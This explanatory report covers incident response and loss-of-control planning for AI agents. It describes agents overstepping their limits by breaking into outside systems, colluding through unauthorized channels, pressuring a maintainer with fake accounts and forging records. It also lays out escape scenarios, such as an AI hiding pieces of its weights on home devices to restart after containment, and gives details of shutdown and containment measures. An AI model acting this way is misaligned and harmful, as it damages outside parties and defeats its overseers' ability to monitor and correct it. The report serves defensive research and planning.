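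Training may explain this behavior. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI reviewed the reasoning its models had written during training. It found that, in rare cases, agents had learned to message each other through improvised channels even when OpenAI had not turned on its official collaboration tool, and that training had then reinforced the habit. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorized messages stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data that other agents were not supposed to have, rose sharply. OpenAI believes the agents developed the habit because training with the official tool rewarded cooperation.

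Finding this required the training records and researchers who could interpret them. A security team could not have found it in network logs. Brennen warned NIST's workshop that it can take weeks to understand why an AI system went wrong.

Some of the evidence also disappears quickly. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is an industry project whose contributors include staff from Cisco, IBM and Microsoft. Its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) recommends saving a model's raw output, because the model may respond differently the next time it receives the same prompt. An agent's memory is even more fragile, because the next request may overwrite it.

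Almost all of this evidence belongs to the developer. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists what investigators need: activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools. Outsiders often lack important parts of this information, such as the model's reasoning. If a criminal had stolen the data, the FBI could compare the attack with others and might eventually seize the criminal's computer, but for the coding agent it would have to get nearly everything from the developer.

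Investigators are better off when one organization built the model and another was running it. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) investigated the behavior, and Anthropic analyzed it independently. In the hypothetical case, the developer is also the operator, so no second organization can check its account this way.

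### Containment

The developer may find it easier to stop the agent than to stop the criminal, because it controls the computers that run its agent but cannot switch off a criminal's laptop. It can also take ordinary response steps. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security for AI agents, advises responders to revoke the agent's credentials, block its outgoing connections, freeze its queue of pending jobs, and save a snapshot of its working environment.

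Responders sometimes wait and watch a human intruder to learn more, and Brennen recommends that every organization have guidance on when to watch and when to step in. Watching an agent teaches the developer less if it already has the agent's prompts, reasoning and commands. Waiting is also riskier, because agents work fast, as they did at Hugging Face. So the developer should usually stop the agent first and study it afterward.

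The developer then has to decide what else to stop. Other agents running the same model may have the same tendency, a concern that rarely arises when a criminal steals one engineer's password. OpenAI eventually halted all training and use of the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, along with the models derived from it. It had trouble finding them all, and it is building a tool to stop tests across the company by type of agent, task or workload.

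Shutting down the coding agent and all its copies can be expensive if they maintain software that the business runs on, so engineers may hesitate to do it. RockCyber's *AI Incident Response Playbook* (2026) suggests several milder measures, such as limiting how often people can use a model, removing some of its features, or barring particular uses. It recommends authorizing all of them in advance so that responders don't have to hold a meeting before acting.

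None of this works well on a copy outside the company's control. If the agent had copied its model's weights to the storage service and run them on rented computers, the developer could revoke every internal key and the copy would still be running.

### Eradication

Eradication starts the same way for an AI agent as in a conventional cyber incident. Engineers look for hidden accounts and altered software, delete them, and rebuild the affected machines from clean copies. With an agent, they also have to check places a conventional cleanup might miss.

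*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) explains why replacing the model may not end an incident. It assumes an attacker has planted a hidden trigger, but much of its advice also applies to an agent that nobody attacked. The instructions an agent reads at startup, its saved memories, its plugins and its tool settings can all carry the problem over to a new model. The paper recommends rebuilding each of these from a source known to be good and keeping backups where ordinary agents cannot reach them. This kind of carryover happened with OpenAI's agents, which left behind keys and code that agents running a different model later used.

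This cleanup removes the criminal's way in. The engineer has a new password, and the company can add a second login check so that a stolen password is not enough. But the coding agent still has whatever tendency led it to copy the data. That tendency is spread through billions of numbers in the model, so no engineer can fix it by correcting a faulty line of code.

The developer can retrain the model, give it stricter instructions, have software block dangerous actions or stop using it. Stricter instructions and safeguards can help a great deal, as OpenAI found when it reran its tests. But tests of a retrained model only estimate how often it will misbehave in situations like those tested, whereas testers can check that a software patch closes a particular hole. Retraining might also teach the model to avoid only the behavior that its monitors can detect.

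CoSAI suggests rolling back to a secure version of the model. That works well if an attacker has tampered with the current version. If the model's tendency to act against its operators developed gradually in training, an earlier version may have a weaker form of it, and the developer would have to decide how weak is acceptable.

OpenAI effectively quarantined its research model by moving the affected versions to restricted storage, removing the copies that researchers had been using, and starting to change the encryption keys.

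### Recovery

When engineers restore systems after an ordinary break-in, they watch for the intruder's return. Here the coding agent is the intruder, so the developer would bring the intruder back by restoring the agent. Gruetzemacher warns that lifting containment before removing the threat "essentially resets the clock" to the conditions before containment.

OpenAI's restart of its hacking tests on July 7 shows how ordinary recovery can go wrong. The company first closed the known flaws, which is reasonable after a human intrusion. But the agents still had the same impossible tasks and were just as persistent, and they found another flaw the next day.

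Since the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI has decided separately for each type of work whether to restore models, with conditions on network access, prompts and monitoring. It did not automatically clear even lower-risk hacking tests to resume. The developer in the hypothetical case could similarly let the agent first suggest code that a person installs, then work on unimportant systems, and regain access to research data only after weeks without trouble.

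Existing guidance does not settle who should approve each step. CoSAI's sample table of responsibilities makes the incident commander accountable for taking a model offline but has no entry for restoring it, although the group recommends leadership approval at key stages of recovery. OpenAI plans to specify who can pause work, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve restoration. A manager whose product launch depends on the model will be tempted to accept too little test evidence. A developer could reduce this risk by requiring approval from someone with no stake in the launch.

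### Review

CoSAI recommends holding a review within one to two weeks of resolving an incident and avoiding blame so that engineers are more willing to admit mistakes. This approach suits the part of the case about the company's defenses, but the search for a cause in training may take longer, so the developer might need a second review. *SoK* also recommends turning the incident into tests for future models. The developer could recreate the slow software tests, put fake research data nearby and check whether each new model leaves the data alone.

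The scope of the review matters as much as its timing. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only July 7–13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The review therefore excluded the June alert, after which staff let the test continue. The two groups also said they had not assessed the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation or planned repairs. METR and Redwood were good choices to study the agents' behavior, but nobody outside OpenAI has published a comparable study of its managers' decisions.

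A review can also miss incidents, as Anthropic's first search did when it left out a set of test runs. Raftari concludes that finding no incidents is weak evidence that none occurred unless the company can show that its records were complete and that its search would have found a problem.

### The malicious insider

The coding agent is comparable to an employee who steals data. Both have valid accounts, know where the company keeps valuable things, and can make theft look like work. The usual defenses against insiders also suit agents: giving each account as little access as possible, having a second person approve sensitive actions, and keeping logs that the account holder cannot edit.

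The comparison between an agent and an employee is less useful once the company has caught the culprit. The threat of losing a job or going to prison can deter an employee, but there is little reason to expect such threats to deter an agent. Dismissing an employee removes that person, but deleting one agent leaves every other copy of the model. However, investigators can put a copy of an agent back in the same situation many times and see what it does, which they cannot do with an employee. Anthropic did this when it replayed its models' attacks.

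### The 1988 Morris worm

Schneier compared the Hugging Face intrusion to the Morris worm, which copied itself from machine to machine and did far more damage than its author intended. No person chose each of the worm's targets, and the same is true of an escaped agent. Defenders had to disconnect machines, warn one another and share fixes quickly, and they would need to do the same if an agent got into many companies at once.

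But the worm kept using the same few methods, so defenders could study one copy and protect everyone. An agent can change its approach when something blocks it, as OpenAI's agents did in July, so a list of the first agent's internet addresses and commands might not help the next victim much.

The Hugging Face agents were also easier to stop than a worm, because the models stayed on OpenAI's computers. On Hugging Face's servers, they installed a small program that checked a public dataset every five seconds for new commands and sent back the results. If OpenAI had switched off the models, the program would have kept checking but received no more commands from them. An agent that could copy its own weights and run them elsewhere would be much more like a worm.

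### The defective product

When a car has faulty brakes, every car of that model may have the same fault, and the manufacturer is responsible for fixing them all. This comparison fits the coding agent's underlying problem better than the other two. It suggests that the developer should stop using every copy of the agent until it has a remedy, and should warn customers if it sells a related model.

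Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) take a similar view of the Hugging Face case in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*. They attribute it to ordinary failures of technical and operational safeguards for which a company can be held accountable, and see no evidence that OpenAI could not have controlled its agents. They argue that talk of "rogue" agents shifts attention from managers' decisions to the model's behavior and helps the company defend itself.

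OpenAI's managers and staff did have several chances to stop the tests, but responders also need to know how the model behaves. Unlike faulty brakes, an agent can tamper with the records of an incident, and an investigator who thought of it only as a product might trust logs that it had edited. A recall also fits poorly when the product has not been released. Federal car-safety regulators can order a manufacturer to recall a car, but no federal agency has a clear power to make a developer stop using an agent internally.

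The insider comparison is therefore most useful for detecting a misbehaving agent, the worm comparison for warning other companies, and the product comparison for fixing the model and deciding when to use it again.

### The case for adding to existing practice

RockCyber advises companies, "Keep your NIST-aligned playbook. Do not fork it." It recommends that they add a step to record prompts and the model's activity, tool use and memory changes. It also recommends that they authorize containment measures in advance, save evidence before clearing an agent's memory, and practice working with CISA and any outside company that hosts the model.

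CoSAI's framework develops this approach further. It keeps NIST's response lifecycle and adds measures for AI systems in each phase. Before containing an incident, responders make forensic copies, including copies of the model's weights. To contain a misbehaving agent, they disable its tools, tighten its permissions and require more authorization for its actions. In the hypothetical case, these steps would stop the copying and preserve most of the evidence.

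In-Q-Tel's 2024 *AI Incident Response Guidebook* addresses the slow search for a cause. Brennen, who presented it to NIST's workshop, recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before anyone deploys it. The plan describes what to do with the system during the weeks when nobody knows what went wrong. Under the coding agent's plan, engineers might take over urgent repairs, less important maintenance would wait, and no copy of the model would be allowed to write to a company system.

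Brennen also lists nine topics for an organization's response policy:

- who takes part in the response
- who makes decisions during an incident
- how to sort incidents by urgency
- how to reproduce and verify an incident
- when to watch a system and when to intervene
- how to keep a reliable record of who has handled the affected systems and data
- what to communicate during and after an incident
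- who is accountable for the response
- who will revise the policy over time

Most of these would look familiar to any security team. Reproducing an incident is the main exception, because an agent may not repeat what it did.

The events of 2026 support this approach fairly well. Hugging Face and OpenAI both stopped the agents with ordinary measures. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to missed warning signs and gaps in monitoring and governance. The intrusion probably would not have happened if OpenAI's staff had stopped the test after the June alert, as a cautious team might have done with any unexplained network scan.

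Another argument for keeping one method is that in an emergency, people fall back on what they have practiced. A separate set of procedures would also be one more thing for companies to learn, and many have not yet updated their plans for AI at all. In a workshop abstract that NIST published, Saul called the four-phase lifecycle "proven" and observed that organizations are deploying AI faster than they are revising their plans.

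However, this guidance is mostly about attackers. CoSAI's one example of "rogue agentic AI" is an agent that closes a curtain when a user says thanks. All six of its sample playbooks deal with attacks or abuse, such as data poisoning and prompt injection, and its scope excludes AI safety. In a more recent article, CoSAI wrote that agents bring security challenges that traditional frameworks "were never designed to handle." In-Q-Tel's guidebook does cover unintentional failures, but it came out before companies had much experience with agents that could break into other networks.

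### The operator's conflict of interest

The argument for separate rules is strongest on who runs the response. If a criminal steals the research data, the developer is a victim and wants the police to catch the thief. But if the developer's own agent takes the data, the developer is also the source of the incident. The logs that would explain what happened could also help a regulator or an opponent in court, and an honest account might delay a very valuable product.

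This conflict matters more when the agent has harmed somebody else. In September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had left about 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI then acknowledged it had not publicly disclosed the episode. Its leaders had known for weeks, according to a Reuters report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The European code of practice that OpenAI had signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but the wiki posts did not clearly count as either.

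Google also did not at first announce that its Gemini model had gotten into the systems of three real organizations during tests that the firm Irregular ran in May. The model guessed a password in one case and used credentials it found in public code in the other two. Google said that the model had stopped each time and that the organizations had been told. It did not announce the incidents at first because it judged that the organizations had suffered no damage, Raftari notes. That judgment may have been reasonable, but Google was assessing the harm its own model had done, and other developers lost the chance to check their tests for the same problem.

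Companies sometimes disclose incidents themselves. Within two weeks of acknowledging the wiki incident, OpenAI published six more cases under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). The framework is an improvement, but OpenAI announced it only after outsiders had found the wiki posts, and the company still decides what to look for.

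Hiring outside experts is already a partial remedy in ordinary cyber response. OpenAI brought in CrowdStrike and others, but it hired them to assist its lawyers. Companies often use this arrangement after a break-in. It can help them keep the experts' findings confidential, so it is not a good way to inform victims or the public.

### Using AI to investigate AI

Agents produce so much evidence that responders increasingly need AI to read it. A developer would naturally use its own best model, which might be the one that copied the data. If that model tends to excuse or overlook such behavior, the investigation could go wrong without anyone noticing. This danger is plausible but unproven, since the published accounts of the Hugging Face intrusion do not describe a model covering up for the agents.

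Responders who switch to a competitor's commercial model can run into the same kind of refusals that Hugging Face's responders did. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advises security teams to plan their forensic tools with such refusals in mind.

CoSAI warns that attackers may target AI tools used in an investigation and suggests running them in isolation. This would help here too, because the coding agent might have left text in the logs that changes how another model reads them. But isolation does not help if the investigating model has the same fault as the coding agent. The developer should use a model from a different company where it can, and have people check a sample of the original records, especially those the model classified as harmless.

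### What separate rules would need to cover

The developer does not need a second method for disabling accounts or rebuilding servers. It does need a few rules that ordinary response plans usually leave out:

- An organization outside the developer's control keeps a copy of the important logs.
- The developer warns possible victims before it understands why the agent acted.
- Somebody with no stake in the model's release approves its return.
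- Investigators do not rely on the suspect model or a close relative of it.

These could be a short supplement to NIST's existing guidance. A company would find it hard to enforce the first and third on itself, so some people want permanent outside oversight. In *Control Failure*, written for the Foundation for American Innovation after OpenAI's disclosure, Dillingham argues that experts should continuously monitor developers' internal work. Developers run their most capable and least restricted models internally before release, so a check at release comes too late. With continuous monitoring, investigators would not have to ask the developer for every record, but outsiders would gain access to some of the developer's most valuable secrets.

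### How the answer changes as systems become more capable

Existing practice is enough for a simple agent that deletes the wrong files by mistake. Engineers take away its access, restore the files and give it narrower permissions. The agent does not try to hide what it did, and nobody has a strong reason to doubt the logs.

For the AI agents of 2026, cyber incident response needs the additions that CoSAI, In-Q-Tel and RockCyber recommend, along with protections against the operator's conflict of interest. These agents can find unknown flaws, cooperate and forge records. But in the cases that developers have disclosed, the agents ran on computers their operators could switch off, and investigators found no sign that the agents had goals beyond their assigned tests.

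Speed will probably strain this arrangement first. OpenAI's rule gives staff 30 minutes to decide whether an alert is false, and a faster agent could do serious damage in that time. OpenAI is working on software that would end a test automatically if nobody answers the alert. Automatic shutdown is harder to justify outside tests. A false alarm during a test wastes some computing time, but one that shut down a hospital's scheduling agent could delay treatment. RockCyber cites research suggesting that a fully automated system needs to be about 99 percent confident to avoid disabling something important by mistake.

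It would be a more serious change if agents could reliably tell when someone was testing or watching them. The developer could then learn little from an agent's written reasoning or from its good behavior before redeployment. It would have to rely on logs and controls the agent could not influence, and might have to retire a model after one serious incident because no test could show the model was safe. Gruetzemacher warns that an agent that knows people are trying to disable it might repeat whatever let it escape, and that it may start running again as containment measures relax.

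If such an agent also had copies on computers that its developer did not control, the developer could no longer end the incident alone. Cloud companies, network operators and governments would have to help cut off the copies. Ordinary incident response has no procedure for an intruder that no one can withdraw.

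## What do response plans written for loss of control propose?

Plans for loss of control propose that developers and governments prepare to stop a dangerous AI system, cut it off from computers and networks, and keep it cut off until they are confident that no working copy remains. In the worst cases, that could mean shutting down data centers, parts of the internet or the power supply. The plans come from think tanks, academics and an AI safety organization, and the US government does not appear to have adopted any of them. They are fairly specific about what to shut down, but give much less detail on how officials would confirm that a loss of control was real or what law would let them order a shutdown.

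### An early proposal for a federal plan

In July 2024, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, examined whether the federal government could detect and respond to sudden AI threats to national security. They worked through three scenarios:

- A developer uses an AI system to speed up its own AI research until its staff can no longer follow or control the work.
- A foreign power steals the weights of a powerful model and uses it without proper safeguards.
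- A company publishes a model's weights, and users find a cheap way around the safeguards that stopped it from helping with biological weapons.

In the first scenario, the system speeds up AI research tenfold. Tests suggest that it will soon be able to deceive its overseers reliably, and it proposes new security measures that the staff cannot properly check. The safety team asks for a pause, but the company's leaders refuse because they fear that a less careful competitor will overtake them. Over the following days or months, the system gains the executives' trust and more computing power, and finally tries to seize control. Wasil and colleagues concede that any particular takeover story is unlikely, but they used this one to look for points where the government could have learned of the danger and acted.

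They found gaps at every stage. A developer's staff would probably notice the danger first, but the federal reporting rules of the time covered formal safety tests, so a discovery made in ordinary work might never reach the government. (President Trump revoked the order behind those rules in January 2025.) An official who heard about it might not know whom to tell. A more senior official might not understand why a model that is good at AI research threatens national security, and one who did understand would have no plan to follow.

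Wasil and colleagues recommend that in the first 48 hours of a loss of control, the government halt the system's development, secure its weights and bring together AI and national security experts. The president and senior advisers would then decide what to do. Wasil and colleagues think the United States would probably nationalize the most dangerous AI development and explore an agreement with China. They recommend mostly prevention for the other two scenarios, because nobody can recall stolen or published weights.

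Several of the ten recommendations would also help with less serious escapes by AI agents. Officials would interview developers' employees regularly and place auditors inside the companies, as the government does with resident inspectors at nuclear plants. A hotline would have staff who can recognize an AI emergency, whereas OpenAI's first notice of the Medicare breach went to a public inbox. A new preparedness office would write plans that list triggers for action and the people to call at AI companies and computing providers, and agencies would practice using the plans.

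Wasil and colleagues also point out that the government may need some information and powers before an emergency starts. It cannot quickly shut down a data center if it does not know where the data center is or has no authority to close it.

### When does an incident become an emergency?

A year later, governments and developers still had no agreed trigger for an emergency response, according to *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organization RAND. Developers' safety frameworks had no consistent approach to escalating a risk, and experts disagreed about which abilities would let a system escape control. Detection depended mainly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking. A model may also behave differently in a test than in use, and there may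 be no one monitoring a model that anyone can download and modify.

Somani and colleagues recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. Governments would track computing resources and consider mandatory reporting. Developers would write escalation procedures, practice them and prepare containment measures that are "rapid and flexible." Firewalls and malware detection would remain essential but might not be enough, and containment could fail if the system had gained control of significant resources before anyone noticed. The escapes of 2026 support the concern about late detection, since operators often took weeks or months to notice them. The agents still depended on their operators' computers, so these escapes did not test whether containment would fail against a system that controlled significant resources.

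The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* offers a scale of five warning levels that could be used to trigger a response. At Level 0, the first, nobody has observed signs of loss of control in research, testing or production. The behavior that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 seems to rule out Level 0, so a government that adopted the scale would immediately have to decide what the next level required it to do.

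Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, classified incidents mainly by cost in *The Loss of Control Playbook*. They reviewed 130 publications and found 40 scenarios that fit at least one of four existing definitions of loss of control. Only 12 had enough detail for an estimate of the economic damage. From these they derived three degrees of failure:

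- A deviation causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain, and its damage stays below about $1.4 billion.
- A bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain.
- A strict loss of control is permanent and affects all of humanity, as extinction would.

Stix and colleagues got the $1.4 billion figure by adjusting a threshold from a 2011 federal risk assessment for inflation. That assessment counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused at least $1 billion in losses. Eight of their 12 scenarios were bounded and four were strict.

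Stix and colleagues do not count deviations as loss of control. One of their examples of a deviation is a coding system that wiped a company's production database despite instructions not to change anything. They worry that calling such events loss of control would be "crying wolf" and make people doubt warnings about worse ones. The 2026 escapes look like deviations on this scale, since nobody has reported losses near $1.4 billion. However, Stix and colleagues warn that some deviations could be early signs of a more serious failure.

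The scale is useful for sorting scenarios but would make a poor emergency trigger, because nobody knows the final cost of an incident while it is happening. It also uses one cost estimate to measure both how much harm an event does and how hard it is to stop, so an event that did enormous damage in an hour and then ended would count as highly persistent. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that cost is an imperfect measure and recommend research on cases in which the two differ.

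The playbook focuses on limits that an organization can set beforehand on where it uses an AI system, which tools and resources the system can reach, and what it may do with them. A water utility, for example, might keep AI away from its pumps altogether, let a system read pressure data without giving it any way to move a valve, or require an operator's approval for each valve movement. The playbook calls for governments to have an emergency procedure but, despite its title, does not contain one.

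Stix and colleagues expect commercial and military competition to weaken such limits. They argue that a capable system will eventually have enough access that a malfunction could cause a loss of control. This could happen even if researchers solved the alignment problem, because a well-aligned system can still malfunction.

### Adversarial and accidental loss of control

The most detailed plan, which Gruetzemacher published in May 2026, is meant for use after prevention has failed. Its response measures apply when regaining control would be extremely costly but still possible. Gruetzemacher also proposes changing infrastructure beforehand so that people would keep some way to intervene even if regaining control were impossible. Robots could be built to stop working unless they regularly received cryptographic authorization from a human-controlled system. Power plants could have physical shutdown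 controls that no computer can override.

These safeguards draw on RAND research into physical and mathematical limits that even a superintelligent system could not get around. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a forum post about that research, notes that defenses able to stop such a system from doing harm would also work if a hostile government or a company were directing it.

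Gruetzemacher divides the manageable cases by cause. In an adversarial loss of control, an AI system intentionally works against the people trying to control it. Loss of control is accidental when people lose control without any system trying to bring that about. For example, trading agents might react to one another so quickly that they drain a financial market before anyone can intervene, or a country could depend on AI for so long that its people lose the skills to run essential services without it.

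An accidental loss of control calls for automatic circuit breakers that engineers install in advance. Stock exchanges already halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when a safety reading exceeds its limit. Circuit breakers can work for AI systems because the problem stops once the systems are disconnected. They are also designed to be reset quickly. A circuit breaker that fails or is tampered with should leave the AI system disconnected.

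An adversarial system would adapt to an automatic measure, so Gruetzemacher recommends graduated escalation, an idea from nuclear strategy. Officials would first isolate particular machines, then disrupt networks, and finally shut down infrastructure. Each step would need approval from a higher level of government and would stay in place until officials had verified that the threat was gone.

For both kinds of incident, Gruetzemacher groups the measures into three classes of severity.

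| Class | Adversarial: escalation | Accidental: circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no significant restrictions on infrastructure | Watch more closely, isolate particular systems, use other AI systems against the intruder | Automatic kill switches, isolated environments, points at which a person must approve an action |
| 1: significant restrictions | Divide or shut down networks, cut off computing power, coordinate with other countries | Emergency shutdown orders from regulators, division of national networks, controls on computing |
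| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Shut down power and industrial production | Shut down systems in several countries and separate their infrastructure |

Class 0 measures affect at most one data center. Class 1 could disable a cloud provider's regional service or a fleet of robots. Class 2 could interrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people, so Gruetzemacher would save it for an imminent threat to humanity's control of its future. Generally, officials should use a class of measures only when the incident threatens roughly as much damage as the measures would cause.

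The July intrusion at Hugging Face resembles Gruetzemacher's example of a Class 0 incident, in which an agent spreads malware from a data center until people detect and stop it, then end the tests or move them somewhere more secure. The framework is supposed to cover only catastrophes, so it is inconsistent for Class 0 to include events that a developer can easily stop without help. The class seems better suited to agent escapes than to loss of control as Gruetzemacher defines it.

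Responders would also have to determine which kind of incident they faced, and Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the framework does not explain how. OpenAI's agents organized themselves and attacked another company, but investigators found no goals beyond the tests. On the first night, a responder could reasonably have suspected either an adversary or runaway automation. If responders wrongly treat an incident as accidental, they may restart a system that is working against them. The opposite mistake could keep businesses and hospitals offline unnecessarily.

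### Why containment has to last until the threat is gone

In Gruetzemacher's framework, containment means denying an AI system the data centers, networks, robots, factories and electricity it needs to operate. The system may still exist afterward, so responders have to neutralize the threat before they restore service. Otherwise, a surviving copy will have the same opportunities as before.

In one scenario, an AI system expects a shutdown, hides pieces of its weights on thousands of home devices, and leaves behind a small program that monitors the news. When the program finds reports that networks are coming back, it reassembles the model, which restarts with knowledge of how its first attempt failed. Gruetzemacher says a copy running this way might be extremely slow, but it could still undo the containment if nobody had prepared for it.

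Neutralizing an accidental threat may only require removing the mechanism the agents used to coordinate. Engineers could then restart the systems in a restricted "safe mode" and check them before restoring full service. With an adversarial system, the surest remedy would be leaving the restrictions in place indefinitely or replacing the affected computers and networks. Gruetzemacher doubts that any government would do this unless the incident had already brought society close to collapse.

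Each day of containment would also cause harm. Food companies, for instance, use digital networks to plan deliveries, so an outage of several days could empty shops far from the original incident. Officials would face strong pressure to restore service before they were sure it was safe.

### Could the United States stop a rogue AI everywhere at once?

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND study, examined three drastic measures: a nuclear electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the internet, and AI tools that would fight the rogue system. The study covered only technical measures that the United States might carry out alone, quickly and worldwide. Vermeer told Vox that when people discuss such scenarios, they "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities."

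**Nuclear pulse.** A nuclear warhead exploding high above the Earth creates an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics on the ground. At full strength, the pulse could induce 500 volts in a one-centimeter antenna, enough to destroy small components. But a windowless building with metal siding would weaken it about tenfold, and large data centers may be especially well shielded. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States with a strong enough pulse would take 50 to 100 detonations. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150, with pauses to let the atmosphere recover.

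The collateral damage could be worse than the damage to the AI system. A pulse might wreck electrical grids while shielded computers and robots survived, leaving people without the power and communications needed to fight back. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear attack and retaliate.

**Internet shutdown.** The United States could try to make the largest network companies withdraw the routing information that directs data across the internet. It would need control of nearly all of these companies at once, and most are probably based abroad. The domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses, might be an easier target because nine of the 12 organizations that run its root servers have headquarters in the United States. But many other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would still work for about another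 day. A capable AI system could also use the numerical addresses directly.

Physically disconnecting the 10 to 20 largest internet exchanges and important groups of undersea cables could disrupt most traffic, but some data would still get through on private networks and satellites. Any of these shutdowns could disrupt banking, public safety and the control of industrial equipment. None would delete the AI system, and people would have to coordinate the search for it without the internet.

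**AI tools.** Vermeer describes two speculative programs. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up the computing power the rogue system needs. A "hunter/killer" AI would find copies of the system and delete them. These programs would do less collateral damage than the other options, and Vermeer thinks they might be more effective. The hunter could use entire data centers, while the rogue system would have to steal its computing power. But a hunter under tight human control might be too weak to defeat the rogue system, and one with more freedom might itself escape control.

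Vermeer concludes that none of the options is likely to be reliable, and that prevention and advance coordination with other countries are therefore more important. The study deliberately left out smaller measures, such as cutting power to a data center, which Vermeer says would probably be better wherever responders can identify a specific target.

Gruetzemacher is somewhat more optimistic about network shutdowns, because even a partial one could disrupt an AI system, though the system would probably keep spreading. Gruetzemacher would also consider using AI tools for containment, but suggests they would be more useful afterward for neutralizing the threat, because they would not immediately cut the system off from power, computers or networks.

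### How the plans compare

| Plan | What triggers action? | Who decides? | Main measures | Legal authority assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | Signs of runaway AI research; "red lines" that officials would define | The president and senior advisers | Halt development, secure the weights, possibly nationalize | Power to stop private development and close data centers, which officials may need in advance |
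| Somani and colleagues | No threshold yet; they recommend agreeing on one | Developers at first, in coordination with governments | Better detection, escalation procedures, rapid containment | Possibly mandatory reporting |
| Stix and colleagues | None for an emergency; the limits apply beforehand | Policymakers and the organizations using AI | Restrict where AI works, what it can reach and what it may do | Little for voluntary limits |
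| Gruetzemacher | Preset limits for circuit breakers; a threat comparable to the harm from containment | Automatic systems, or officials at rising levels | Three classes of shutdown, then neutralization | Emergency powers over computing, networks and power |
| Vermeer | A likely, imminent and catastrophic threat | The US government | Nuclear pulse, internet shutdown or AI tools | Control over network companies, including foreign ones |

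For the largest emergencies, the plans mostly assume that the president or other top officials would decide how to respond. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar assumption in a RAND exercise whose players acted as the National Security Council committee that advises the president. But no federal agency has clear authority even to make a developer stop using an agent internally, so a president who wanted to follow one of these plans would first need lawyers to find a legal basis for it.

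Many of the proposed steps match the ordinary cyber lifecycle. The contact lists and drills that Wasil and colleagues recommend are part of preparation, and the detection criteria that Somani and colleagues want belong to detection and analysis. Gruetzemacher proposes containment, neutralization and recovery, which correspond to NIST's third phase, and also says responders should learn from each incident. OpenAI's planned software for ending a test when nobody answers an alert is essentially a Class 0 circuit breaker.

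Other steps have no real counterpart in ordinary incident response. A company disconnects its own machines, but under a Class 1 or 2 response, a government would disconnect people and businesses that had nothing to do with the incident. It would need plans to feed them and keep hospitals running. Nationalizing AI development or negotiating a treaty with China is also well outside what a security team does after a break-in.

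### Objections and replies

The scenarios are speculative, since nobody has yet seen a loss of control in the strict sense. Wasil and colleagues reply that governments already prepare for terrorist attacks and pandemics without knowing when or how they will happen. Experts may not agree about the danger from AI until an emergency is very close, and preparing for one does not slow innovation. This is a strong argument for contact lists and drills, which cost little if the danger never comes, but a much weaker one for nationalizing AI development. Some of the warning signs became less hypothetical in 2026, when agents cooperated secretly and attacked outsiders, though ordinary measures were enough to stop them.

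A false alarm could also do more harm than most real incidents, so Gruetzemacher generally opposes automatic circuit breakers for Class 2 measures and would require extremely high confidence that the threat was real. But the framework does not explain how to verify a threat, and Gruetzemacher concedes that officials may be unable to do so quickly. Gruetzemacher also suggests that infrastructure operators may need standing instructions to shut down if nobody can reach them, but under such instructions an ordinary communications failure could set off a disaster.

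A government with emergency powers to shut down networks or take over AI companies might also use them against its political opponents, or keep them after the danger had passed. Gruetzemacher says recovery should restore democratic government and avoid concentrating power. Requiring approval at higher levels would prevent a junior official from acting rashly, but it would not restrain a president who wanted to misuse the powers. Neither Gruetzemacher nor Wasil and colleagues propose court review or an expiry date. Wasil and colleagues do raise the opposite danger, that a company's leaders could use a powerful AI system to overthrow the government. Some emergency power over developers would help prevent that.

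Finally, leaders might never authorize the harshest measures. RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* asked 24 American experts in early 2025 about 11 categories of legal and policy measures. They considered most options neither very feasible nor very desirable, and grew more skeptical over three rounds of questions. The study was about reducing the chance of a catastrophe, and leaders might accept harsher measures once a catastrophe had begun. But by then it would be too late to pass laws, install shutdown controls or stockpile food.

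Gruetzemacher proposes making shutdowns less harmful so that leaders would be more willing to order them. Backup power and reserves of food and medicine would reduce the harm, and would also help in other disasters. Gruetzemacher adds that a credible threat of shutdown might deter an AI system from trying to take control, but this assumes that the system would weigh the risk much as a human adversary does. The reserves would be useful even if that assumption is wrong. Researchers have studied how to feed people after a catastrophic loss of infrastructure, but according to Gruetzemacher, no government has acted on their findings.

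## What have exercises shown about readiness?

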